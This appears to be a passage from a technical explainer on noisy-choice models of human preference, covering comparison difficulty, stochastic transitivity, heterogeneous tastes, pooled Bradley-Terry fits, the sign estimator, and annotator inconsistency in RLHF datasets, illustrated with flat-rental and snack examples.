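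Hess and Rose reject this interpretation. If some people choose more carefully than others, all of their weights will be larger, so the weights will be correlated across people. A model with correlated tastes can reproduce that pattern, which would also arise if some people cared more about everything. Hess and Rose attribute the better fit to a more flexible distribution of weights. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that differences in noise and proportional differences in all the weights would produce the same observed choices. Their results are therefore good evidence that people's weights tend to rise and fall together, but not that noise is the reason. Hess and Rose allow that additional measurements could separate the two explanations, and response times are one candidate.

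### Why some noise helps

A perfectly consistent person's choices reveal only how they rank the options, which isn't always enough to make a decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a risky action that leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss of 10. If the safe alternative is worth 0, a perfectly consistent person prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 5 or 20. But the gamble is worth taking on average only if the win is worth more than 10.

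Suppose the person follows the noisy-rational model and picks the safe outcome over the loss 88% of the time. The log odds are 2 for a gap of 10. If the person picks the win over the safe outcome 73% of the time, the log odds are 1 and the win is worth 5. If they pick it 98% of the time, the log odds are 4 and the win is worth 20. The analyst doesn't need to know β, because it cancels when they divide the log odds for one choice by the log odds for the other.

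Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*: with unlimited data, comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless comparisons do. They stress that this depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the sizes of the gaps.

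Noise is useful when the gaps between the options are fixed and wide. If the offer is fixed at 100 euros above the balance point and we know β, the answers are most informative about the size of the gap when β is 0.024, which makes the tenant err about 8% of the time. The standard error from 100 answers is then 15 euros. It rises to 41 euros if β is 0.005, because the answers are too random, and to about 150 euros if β is 0.1, because the tenant almost never errs. A questioner who can adjust the offer is better off with a less noisy tenant, since even that tenant will give mixed answers to an offer close to the balance point.

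The sizes that an analyst infers also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. Suppose we know that the tenant picks the better of two flats 75% of the time when it is better by 55 euros a month. The table gives the gap that would produce two higher rates under different distributions of the noise in the comparison:

| Distribution of the noise | Gap at 90% (euros) | Gap at 99% (euros) |
|---|---|---|
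| Uniform (errors have a maximum size) | 88 | 108 |
| Normal | 105 | 190 |
| Logistic | 110 | 230 |
| Cauchy (very large errors are common) | 169 | 1,750 |

The order of the options is the same in every row. The normal and logistic distributions again differ mainly in the tails, and the more extreme distributions differ far more. So the estimated strength of a preference depends much more on the distribution the analyst assumes when the preference is confident than when it is moderate.

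With enough closely spaced options, an analyst could avoid the assumption. Suppose the tenant picks flat A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. If the probability depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, the two gaps must be equal, whatever the shape of the curve. An analyst could use a long chain of these equal steps to measure other gaps. The economist Gerard Debreu studied how choice probabilities relate to measurable utility in the 1950s, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*.

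The choice between A and C, two steps apart, then provides evidence about the curve. The tenant would pick A 90% of the time with logistic noise, 91% with normal noise and 85% with Cauchy noise. Telling logistic from normal noise would take a few thousand answers. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes a practical version of this idea that estimates the curve and the strengths together from the data, requiring only that the curve never falls. But the method still assumes that the same curve applies to every pair.

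## Options that are hard to compare even when one is much better

In the earlier example of two flats that also differ in size, light and neighbours, the tenant picks the farther one only 60% of the time, although it is better by 200 euros a month. The noisy-rational model can produce this rate only if β is a tenth of its usual value for this one pair. The extra noise is an example of *comparison difficulty*, which is noise that comes from how hard two options are to compare, regardless of how close they are in utility. Si notes that other researchers have called it similarity, comparability or complexity.

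A tenant choosing between two apartments may not know how to weigh a quiet street against a sunny kitchen. The choice may also require a calculation, for example if one rent includes heating and the other doesn't, or knowledge that the tenant lacks, such as how thin the walls are. An analyst can't distinguish a hard comparison from a small difference in value by asking about the same pair again, so they need choices between other pairs and an assumption about how difficulty varies across pairs.

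### How much the difficulty may vary

Si compares three models that make progressively weaker assumptions. The strictest is simple scalability, in which only the utilities of the two options, u(x) and u(y), matter. The other two models add a difficulty c(x, y) for each pair:

P(choose x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y))/c(x, y)),

where F is an S-shaped curve. In the *moderate utility* model, c behaves like a distance. Comparing A with C can't be harder than comparing A with B and B with C put together. The *weak utility* model drops that restriction, so any pair can be as hard as the analyst likes.

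Suppose flat A is better than B by 55 euros, and B is better than C by 110 euros. If F is the logistic curve with β at 0.02 and both comparisons have a difficulty of 1, people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. A is better than C by 165 euros, so if that comparison also has a difficulty of 1, people choose A 96% of the time. Moderate utility allows a difficulty of up to 2, which would lower the figure to 84%. Weak utility would also allow a difficulty of 10, which would lower it to 58%.

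An analyst can't observe utilities or difficulties, but each model restricts the choice probabilities themselves. The restrictions apply whenever people choose A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity*, which simple scalability implies, requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires a rate above the smaller of the two, unless all three rates are equal. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that they choose A over C at least half the time. For the three flats, the models imply the following:

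| Model | What determines the probability | Chance of choosing A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The utility gap, with the same β for every pair | Exactly 96% |
| Simple scalability | The two utilities | More than 90% |
| Moderate utility | The gap divided by a distance | More than 75% |
| Weak utility | The gap divided by any difficulty | More than 50% |

The strong condition holds under simple scalability because A is higher than B on the utility scale, so A must do better against C than B does. Moderate utility implies only a weaker condition. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, while the difficulty of comparing A and C is at most the sum of the difficulties for those two pairs. Dividing the summed gaps by the summed difficulties gives a number between the two pairs' own ratios of gap to difficulty. The ratio for A and C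 is therefore at least as large as the smaller of those two, so choices between A and C can't be closer to an even split than choices in whichever of the other pairs is closer to even.

He and Natenzon (2024) prove in *Moderate Utility* that the moderate condition is the only testable implication of the moderate utility model, so any choice probabilities that satisfy it fit the model for some utilities and distances. They also show that several well-known models are moderate utility models, including covariance probit, in which the noise is normal and may be correlated between options, as in Thurstone's full law.

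The weaker conditions are easy to satisfy. If we drew the three probabilities at random, simple scalability would fit a quarter of the draws, moderate utility half and weak utility three quarters. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the choices of all 28 people in a study of moral preferences satisfied weak utility, but that models with tighter limits on the error rate performed poorly. This supports the idea that each person had a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show how far apart the options were. Pooled data are harder to interpret, because the combined choices of people with different tastes can violate strong transitivity even if nobody finds any comparison difficult.

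All three models assume that people choose the better option more than half the time, so the majority choice still reveals which option is better. But the size of the majority no longer reveals how much better it is.

### Adding up the gains and losses

In Thurstone's full law, some pairs can be easier to compare than others because a person's reactions to the two options are more closely correlated. Suppose the tenant's reaction to each flat has a standard deviation of 60 euros. If the reactions are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 85 euros, and the tenant picks a flat that is better by 30 euros 64% of the time. But if the flats are on two floors of the same building, whatever raises or lowers the tenant's opinion of one will usually do the same for the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 27 euros, and the tenant picks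 the better flat 87% of the time.

Paulo Natenzon's Bayesian probit model (2019) builds on the same idea. A person forms a noisy impression of each option's value and combines it with prior beliefs, and two options are easier to compare when the errors in the impressions are more correlated. Shubatt and Yang (2024) point out a limitation in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. Everyone can see that an 80% chance of $10 and a certain $5 are both better than nothing. The model makes both comparisons free of error only if the errors for each prospect are perfectly correlated with the errors for getting nothing, and therefore with each other. It then implies that nobody ever hesitates between the two prospects.

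In Shubatt and Yang's model, the person receives a noisy signal about which of two options is better. If the signal has precision τ, the person picks the better option with probability Φ(√τ), which is 50% when τ is 0 and 84% when it is 1. Two principles determine τ. Under similarity, options with a given utility gap are easier to compare if they are more alike feature by feature, because there is less to trade off. Under dominance, a comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good as the other in every feature.

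Both principles hold if the ease of comparison rises with the utility gap divided by the sum of the differences in utility on each feature, ignoring their signs. In terms of what a person gains and loses by taking the better option, this ratio is

r = (gains − losses)/(gains + losses).

It is 1 if there are no losses and 0 if the gains and losses cancel out. Shubatt and Yang then convert r into a choice probability:

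P(choose the better option) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ.

Here κ is the chance of a mistake when one option dominates, much like a lapse, and γ sets the shape of the curve. With the values they use in simulations, κ = 0 and γ = 0.5, the same gap of 200 euros can produce very different choices:

| The better flat, compared with the other | Gains (euros) | Losses (euros) | r | Chance of choosing it |
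|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros cheaper, otherwise identical | 200 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 400 euros cheaper, 30 minutes farther | 400 | 200 | 0.33 | 59% |
| The same, and also larger (worth 300) but darker (costing 300) | 700 | 500 | 0.17 | 54% |

The noisy-rational model with β at 0.02 would predict 98% in every row.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, a confident choice doesn't have to reflect a large utility gap. If two flats are identical except that one costs a euro less, r is 1 and the tenant always takes the cheaper one, while the noisy-rational model predicts that the tenant will take it only slightly more than half the time. Multiplying all the differences by ten doesn't change how hard the choice is. A flat that is 40 euros cheaper and three minutes farther away is as hard to judge as one that is 400 euros cheaper and 30 minutes farther, although the utility gap is 20 euros in the first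 case and 200 in the second.

An analyst who knows the right formula can still work out the tenant's balance point. When the flats differ only in rent and commute, r is (x − m)/(x + m), so a 59% acceptance rate at 400 euros implies that r is 1/3 and m is 200 euros. But the analyst has to know which features differ, as well as the choice and the price.

Shubatt and Yang extend the same measure to lotteries by lining up their outcomes from worst to best. Compared with a certain $5, the 80% chance of $10 pays $5 less in the worst fifth of cases and $5 more in the rest. For a person who cares only about the average payout, the gains are $4, the losses are $1 and r is 0.6. For payments at different dates, Shubatt and Yang compare the running totals of the two options.

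### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

To test the measure, Shubatt and Yang needed comparisons whose difficulty they could calculate in advance. In one experiment, participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data usage they knew. Each plan had two to four kinds of charge, but one plan was always cheaper overall, and the researchers paid participants according to how much money their choices saved. In a second experiment, participants chose between real payments of $1 to $40 at dates up to two years away. Across the two experiments, participants made more than 66,000 decisions on 1,759 different choice problems. For lotteries, the researchers used existing data on over a million decisions across nearly 10,000 problems.

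The researchers measured difficulty mainly by how often people changed their answer when they saw the same choice again. For phone plans, people did so about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when r was lowest. The figures for delayed payments were similar. For lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. When r was lower, people were also less sure of their answers, slower to decide and more likely to choose the option that was worse by the researchers' calculations.

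The phone plans provide the clearest evidence because the researchers knew the exact difference in cost. The relationship between r and inconsistency stayed the same when they held that difference constant, so closeness in value can't explain it. But choosing a phone plan for someone else is largely arithmetic. The experiment shows that adding up gains and losses is hard even when a person knows how much each one matters. It doesn't test what happens when the person is unsure how much to care about sunlight. For lotteries and delayed payments, the researchers had to estimate people's preferences from their choices before calculating r, although assuming that people cared only about a lottery's average payout gave nearly the same values of r.

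Even for the hardest lotteries, people who faced the same lottery twice changed their answer less than a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed a coin. Some may have remembered their first answer, since the repeated lotteries came one right after the other. Others may have had a firm opinion that differed from other people's.

The model also predicts how often people chose each option. For lotteries, it explained 72% of the variation in choice rates, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people distort probabilities and payoffs. For delayed payments, it explained 89%, compared with 79% for a model of hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays. For phone plans, it explained only 36%, about the same as the best competing model. Shubatt and Yang trained flexible models, including a neural network,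 to estimate how much of the variation was predictable. Their model captured over 90% of the predictable variation for lotteries and delayed payments and 70% for phone plans.

The data provide less evidence about exactly how to measure the distance between options. He and Natenzon had earlier proposed a model that uses straight-line distance, which makes some choices with trade-offs easier than choices without any. Suppose three features matter equally. An option that is better by 4 on one feature and equal on the others has a gap of 4 and a straight-line distance of 4. An option that is better by 2 and 3 on two features but worse by 1 on the third also has a gap of 4, but its distance is only 3.7, so the model predicts that people will choose it more reliably. Shubatt and Yang found that a flexible family of such distances fitted the phone-plan choices about as well overall as their own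 measure, but that the data strongly rejected the family's predictions about mistakes when one plan dominates.

Another experiment changed the difficulty while keeping the options the same. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, which pays the same on average. But when they choose between each lottery and a list of certain amounts, they tend to put a higher price on the riskier one. Shubatt and Yang argue that the riskier lottery is harder to compare with certain money, and that people who are unsure where an option belongs on a list place it nearer the middle. They therefore had some of their 151 participants value the lotteries against different chances of winning $24, which are easier to compare with the riskier lottery. These participants valued the safer lotteries more highly on average, in line with people's direct choices.

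Participants' reported uncertainty changed in the same direction. By the researchers' measure, they were 56% less certain about the riskier lotteries than the safer ones when valuing them in money, but 16% more certain when valuing them in chances. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation across different lotteries. It also means that asking people to name a price doesn't reliably avoid the problems of a hard comparison, because the difficulty can bias the price as well as make it noisier.

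### Using the model's own uncertainty

An older approach measures difficulty by how evenly matched the options are. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, first calculate the probability Q of each option from its utility, using the standard logistic formula. They then calculate the *entropy* of the choice:

H = −Σ Q ln Q.

Entropy (H) is zero if one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all the options are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of options, so it rises as options are added. Swait and Adamowicz let β change with entropy by setting β = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²). The squared term allows noise to rise and then fall as entropy increases. They expected this pattern because people find moderately hard choices confusing, while in the hardest choices the options are nearly the same.

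They fitted the model to ten datasets. Four recorded real choices, such as yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work, and six came from surveys about hypothetical choices. Allowing the noise to vary significantly improved the fit in eight of the ten. In four of those eight, noise rose with entropy and then fell, and in the other four it fell throughout, so the most evenly matched choices were not the noisiest in any of the eight.

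One of the datasets contains 567 choices among three flats to rent. In the fitted formula, noise peaks at an entropy of 0.31, which would arise if one flat had a 93% chance of being chosen and the other two shared the rest. At a three-way tie, the standard deviation of the noise is about a third as large as at the peak. On this evidence, close choices would be even more informative than the standard model implies. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when the choice is close, but they also say that differences in taste could explain some of the apparent changes in noise.

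This measure is circular because the analyst calculates difficulty from the utilities, then uses it to judge whether a split in choices came from similar utilities or from a hard comparison. With two options, entropy depends only on the size of the utility gap, so the model still gives every pair with the same gap the same choice probability. It changes the shape of the S-curve without adding a second source of difficulty. A pair of flats that differ only in rent would have the same entropy as a pair that differ in ten ways if the utility gaps were equal.

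Swait and Adamowicz considered measuring the distance between the options' features instead, but decided against it partly because features measured in euros, minutes and square metres have no common unit. Shubatt and Yang avoid this problem by converting each difference into utility. So their measure also depends on estimated preferences, except where the researchers set the value of each feature themselves, as they did with phone plans.

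### Not knowing what an option is worth

People can also be unsure about the value of a single option before they compare it with anything. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, showed students pictures of 200 snacks and asked how pleased they would be to eat each one and how sure they were. Each student rated every snack three times. The surer they were about a snack, the less their ratings of it varied, though the typical correlation was a modest −0.25. Reported certainty therefore at least partly reflects how consistently people rate an option.

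In a second study, 50 people rated 150 snacks and chose between 100 pairs, and the researchers analysed data from 44 of them. The curve relating choices to rating differences appeared to be about 50% steeper for pairs whose ratings people were surer of. But the estimate was imprecise (p = 0.108), so the study doesn't establish that uncertainty about value makes choices noisier. There is clearer evidence that people were more confident in a choice when they had been surer of the two ratings, even when the difference between the ratings was the same. This effect was about a quarter as large as the effect of the rating difference.

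People also chose the snack they were surer about more often than the ratings predicted. If this tendency is general, uncertainty about one option both flattens the choice curve and shifts the point at which people are equally likely to choose either option. For example, a tenant who knows one neighbourhood well might turn down a flat in an unfamiliar one even at a rent that would make the two equally attractive on average. An observer couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the tenant disliked the unfamiliar neighbourhood or just didn't know it.

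### Whether a consistent choice is a good one

The most direct way to measure difficulty is to ask people how hard a choice is. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished study, researchers had people rate the difficulty of each choice in a survey about health risks. The usual calculated measures didn't fully explain the ratings, which depended on how complex the options were, how similar they were in utility and how much mental effort people had available.

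Measures of how difficult a choice is can disagree even when they are accurate. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) compare three: how random a person's choices are, how confident the person is of having picked the better option, and how well the person understands the choice, meaning the average utility of what the person ends up with. They prove that even if a change improves two of these, the third can get worse.

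One of their counterexamples involves two options, A and B. One of them is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 10. All four combinations are equally likely. We can think of A and B as flats that a tenant sees in one of two listing formats, each of which gives an imperfect indication of which flat is better. The tenant draws the right conclusions from the listing, with these results:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 |
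|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when it is better by 10 | 49% | 48% |
| Chooses B when it is better by 10 | 50% | 48% |
| Chooses A when it is better by 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Chooses B when it is better by 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 71.5% |
| Average utility | 2.925 | 2.875 |

Choices are less random with the second format in all four cases. The tenant is also more confident, and rightly so, because the second format leads to the better flat more often overall. But the tenant is worse off, because the second format prevents some mistakes with a loss of 1 and causes a smaller number with a loss of 10. Randomness and confidence don't measure the size of a mistake. Randomness also doesn't measure whether the more common choice is the right one, and with the second format the tenant picks the worse flat 52% of the time when the gap is large.

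Chambers and colleagues also show that if the better option wins at least half the time in every case, less randomness in every case does mean a higher average utility. This condition holds under simple scalability, moderate utility and weak utility, but not in the counterexample. Under the logistic formula, all three measures always move together. A researcher who assumes that formula can therefore treat consistency, confidence and understanding as interchangeable, but only because the formula rules out the cases in which they move differently.

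When people earn a fixed reward for every correct answer, as in many perception experiments, every mistake loses the same amount. Average confidence then equals average payoff, although randomness can still move the other way. We should therefore be cautious about applying results about tilted bars to choices between flats, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

Chambers and colleagues propose another measure, the amount a person would have to receive to switch to the option they didn't choose. In their model, this amount, measured in units of utility, always ranks situations in the same order as understanding does. In the example, the tenant would need an average of 0.35 to switch with the first format and 0.25 with the second, so the measure correctly identifies the first as better. The result assumes people can state the amount accurately. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest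 this is hardest when an option is difficult to compare with money.

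## Even splits caused by disagreement or by unsettled preferences

Most datasets pool many people who each answer a question once. If 60% of tenants choose the farther flat, every tenant may be undecided, with a 60% chance of choosing it, or 60% of them may always choose it while the other 40% never do.

The difference matters to the landlord because it changes how tenants would respond to a rent cut. If everyone wavers and β is 0.02, each tenant prefers the farther flat by about 20 euros, and cutting its rent by another 50 would raise its share to 80%. If there are two firm camps, each might prefer the flat it chose by 300 euros, and the same cut would win over almost nobody. Asking everyone twice would help distinguish the two cases, because firm tenants would always repeat their answer, while wavering tenants who had forgotten their first answer would repeat it only 52% of the time. But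 few datasets contain repeated questions.

### Three snacks

Si reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. 84% chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over fruit snacks. Given the first two results, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 88% for the last pair, and even simple scalability requires at least 84%.

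Differences in how hard the snacks are to compare can explain the shortfall. Suppose everyone ranks KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last, but finds it harder to compare a chocolate with fruit snacks than to compare the two chocolates. With a logistic curve, all three percentages fit if the comparison with fruit snacks is about 12 times as hard. KitKat's lead in value over fruit snacks would then be more than three times its lead over M&M's, even though people choose KitKat less reliably over fruit snacks than over M&M's.

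Differing tastes can produce the same percentages without anyone wavering. Si gives this example:

| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Everyone except the 16% who rank KitKat last chooses it over M&M's, and 61% (58% plus 3%) choose it over fruit snacks. In this population, fruit snacks are the favourite of 39% of people. If the split is instead explained by the difficulty of the choice, fruit snacks are nobody's favourite, and the people who chose them over KitKat made a mistake.

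### Patterns that rule out one explanation

Si works out which percentages a mixture of people could produce if each person satisfied simple scalability but tastes could differ in any way. Si calls such percentages *collectively rationalizable*. For three options, the condition is

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A person with a firm ranking makes either one or two of these three choices, because making all three, or none, would mean their preferences were circular. The average across many people must therefore be between 1 and 2, and Si shows that these limits also hold for people who waver. The snack percentages add up to 181%, or an average of 1.81 choices per person, which is within these limits.

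Now suppose that people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Differing tastes alone can't explain these rates. If everyone had a firm ranking, at most 10% would rank B above A and at most 10% would rank C above B, so at least 80% would choose A over C. The rates do fit a shared ranking with one hard comparison. Si's results also imply that if everyone finds the same pair hardest, that pair must be A and C.

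A voting cycle has the opposite implication. If a third of people rank the options A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. If everyone had the same ranking, difficulty couldn't explain this, because the majority would still choose the higher-ranked option in each pair. The snack data contain a cycle in which M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each 58% of the time.

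| A over B | B over C | A over C | Can difficulty alone explain it? | Can differing tastes alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes |
| 65% | 65% | 10% | No | No |

The last row needs both. Si produces it by mixing two equal groups that each show the 90–90–60 pattern but rank the options differently.

Si applied the test to the snacks and to a study of perception, in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. That study collected 40 answers to each of 4,800 comparisons. The table shows how often each explanation failed to fit a set of five options, and how often it would fail on random percentages:

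| Explanation | Snacks | Images | Random percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same utilities, simple scalability | 99% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Same ranking, any pattern of difficulty | 26% | 7% | 88% |
| Differing tastes, simple scalability | 0% | 0.7% | 95% |

A model of differing tastes fit the real data better than a model of difficulty, even though it rules out more possible patterns, so its good fit isn't just a product of flexibility. But the fit isn't evidence that all the comparisons were equally easy. Si shows that once tastes can differ, adding the moderate utility model's distance-like difficulty doesn't expand the range of possible percentages for five or fewer options. Si checked sets of three, four and five options, so the test couldn't have detected the kind of difficulty that Shubatt and Yang measured.

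Repeated answers are more direct evidence that tastes differ. In another part of the snack experiment, the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Nine of them always chose fruit snacks over the bar and the bar over M&M's, while six always did the reverse. Some may have just repeated answers they remembered, but almost half the group had firm preferences, split between these two opposite rankings.

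### What pooling does to estimated utilities

The usual reward model has a single reward function for all annotators, so fitting it treats disagreement as noise. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the three snack comparisons alone would rank fruit snacks above M&M's, although 58% of people chose M&M's over fruit snacks. When every pair has the same number of answers, the model ranks options by their total wins, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. KitKat has 45 wins, fruit snacks 25 and M&M's only 23, because M&M's lost so heavily to KitKat.

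A developer might instead want the average utility of each option across people. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a pooled fit can get the sign of the average difference in utility between two options wrong. In a version of its example adapted to tenants, 70% prefer the farther flat by 50 euros and 30% prefer the nearer one by 500. On average, tenants lose 115 euros by taking the farther flat. But with β at 0.02, about 51% of answers favour the farther flat, and the pooled fit puts it ahead by 2 euros. If the minority stood to lose 5,000 euros, the result would hardly change, because those tenants already choose the nearer flat almost every time.

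When options differ in several features, the pooled fit estimates a distorted average of people's weights. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, each person counts in proportion to p(1 − p), averaged over the comparisons. The same factor appears in the Fisher information. Someone who splits 60–40 on every comparison would count about 12 times as much as someone who splits 98–2. A person's influence on the estimate therefore levels off as their preferences get stronger, whereas in a true average it would keep growing.

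The calculation assumes that β is the same for everyone. If it isn't, the average in euros could be quite different.

The *sign estimator* chooses the utilities that agree with as many of the recorded choices as possible, instead of those that maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The fit then depends only on which option in each pair has the higher estimated utility, not on how much higher it is.

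This works if tastes are symmetric around the average. Suppose two flats have the same average utility. For every tenant who prefers the first by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so the split is even. Making the first flat better for everyone raises its share above half. The majority in each pair therefore chooses the option with the higher average utility. Utilities that agree with every majority also agree with as many individual choices as possible.

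If the comparisons are varied enough, the method recovers the relative sizes of the average weights, but not their overall scale. It also needs a lot of data. Aouad and colleagues guarantee an error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as many answers, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate.

Aouad and colleagues' own 70–30 example isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator gives the wrong result there too, because 51% of the answers favour the farther flat. They acknowledge that no method can recover the average utility for every possible distribution of tastes.

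They tested the method on 200 AI personas, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one to the other. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each persona, treated these as the truth, and simulated choices from them. The angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator, compared with about 90° for unrelated weights. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average was about 12% with the standard fit and 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked who gave each answer and sorted people into two, three or five groups.

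The tastes in this test weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But the simulated choices followed the logistic formula, and the differences between personas were only as realistic as GPT-4o-mini could make them. We don't yet know whether real annotators would produce similar gains.

### People who would say "either"

So far, each person has had a definite utility for each option, even if their choices were noisy. Some people may not have definite utilities. A tenant might be sure to refuse an offer below 150 euros and sure to accept one above 250, but have no preference in between. This tenant has a range of balance points instead of a single one. Economists call preferences *incomplete* if a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good.

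Some people also choose at random on purpose. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) describes an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which people compared lotteries with a list of certain payments and could ask for a random choice between the two. Under standard theory, a person should ask for this for at most one payment on the list, the one exactly as good as the lottery. More than 70% of people asked for it for two or more. The paper also describes an experiment in which choices between real goods were more consistent when people could defer a decision than when they had to choose. Forcing people to choose may therefore create some of the noise that analysts later try to model.

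Duffy and Smith's own experiment tested whether people report indifference consistently. They showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more for choosing longer ones. The longer line was always 240 pixels, the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and people knew the lines were never equal. Each person saw each of the 12 pairs ten times. Five times they had to pick a line, and five times they could also let a computer toss a coin to decide.

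When the difference was one pixel and people had to pick, they chose the longer line 49.7% of the time, so they apparently couldn't tell the lines apart. Yet when the coin was available, they used it only 19% of the time, and just one person used it all five times. Across all the pairs, people used the coin at least once for a given pair in 518 cases, but they used it every time in only three of those cases.

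An "either" button therefore doesn't neatly separate ties from preferences. People used the coin less as the difference in length grew, down to 2% of the time at 30 pixels, so their use of it gave some information about how close the lines were, but that information was noisy. People may also have been reluctant to use the coin because they knew one line was longer, which wouldn't apply to two equally attractive flats.

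Annotators of chatbot responses also report ties when they can. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like responses that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. In 18% of the 821 judgments it analyses, people said that the two responses were about the same. If they could only choose one response or the other, they would have had to pick a winner in those cases too.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

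*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the answers used to train AI systems aren't preferences. It draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

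Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets of ratings on a scale of up to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

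The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the researchers judged the prompts in 392 of the 673 pairs to differ in harmfulness. They considered the prompts in the other 281 pairs equivalent, and 17% of these pairs had ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the response, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced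 or evasive.

These proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The data were also ratings rather than comparisons, and a person can use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next and still always pick the same response from a pair.

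The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, the researchers measured inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who considers some privacy questions harmless and others serious would score as inconsistent without contradicting themselves.

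The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, but strict annotators may look consistent just because they rate nearly everything on a harmful theme close to 100. The simulation behind the claim drew five annotators per prompt. Keeping only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. There was no comparison with randomly chosen halves, so we can't tell how many close verdicts would have changed anyway.

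### Ordinary noise or no preference

People who follow the noisy-rational model also contradict themselves. If someone chooses an option with probability p, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at the balance point, 21% for our tenant at 300 euros and 4% at 400. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. But they object that standard models treat this person the same as someone with no preference or someone reacting to the wording.

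If contradictions are ordinary noise, they should be most common when people see little difference between the options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this with real comparisons. Ten people repeated 75 judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 59% of the time if they had first called it slightly better, and 74% if they had called it much better.

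The difference is in the direction that the noise explanation predicts, but with so few judgments it could easily be chance. The 74% is harder to explain by noise near indifference. If two answers are independent, it means that people pick the favoured response only about 85% of the time, which is low for a response they consider much better. Some people may have changed their minds or never had a settled view.

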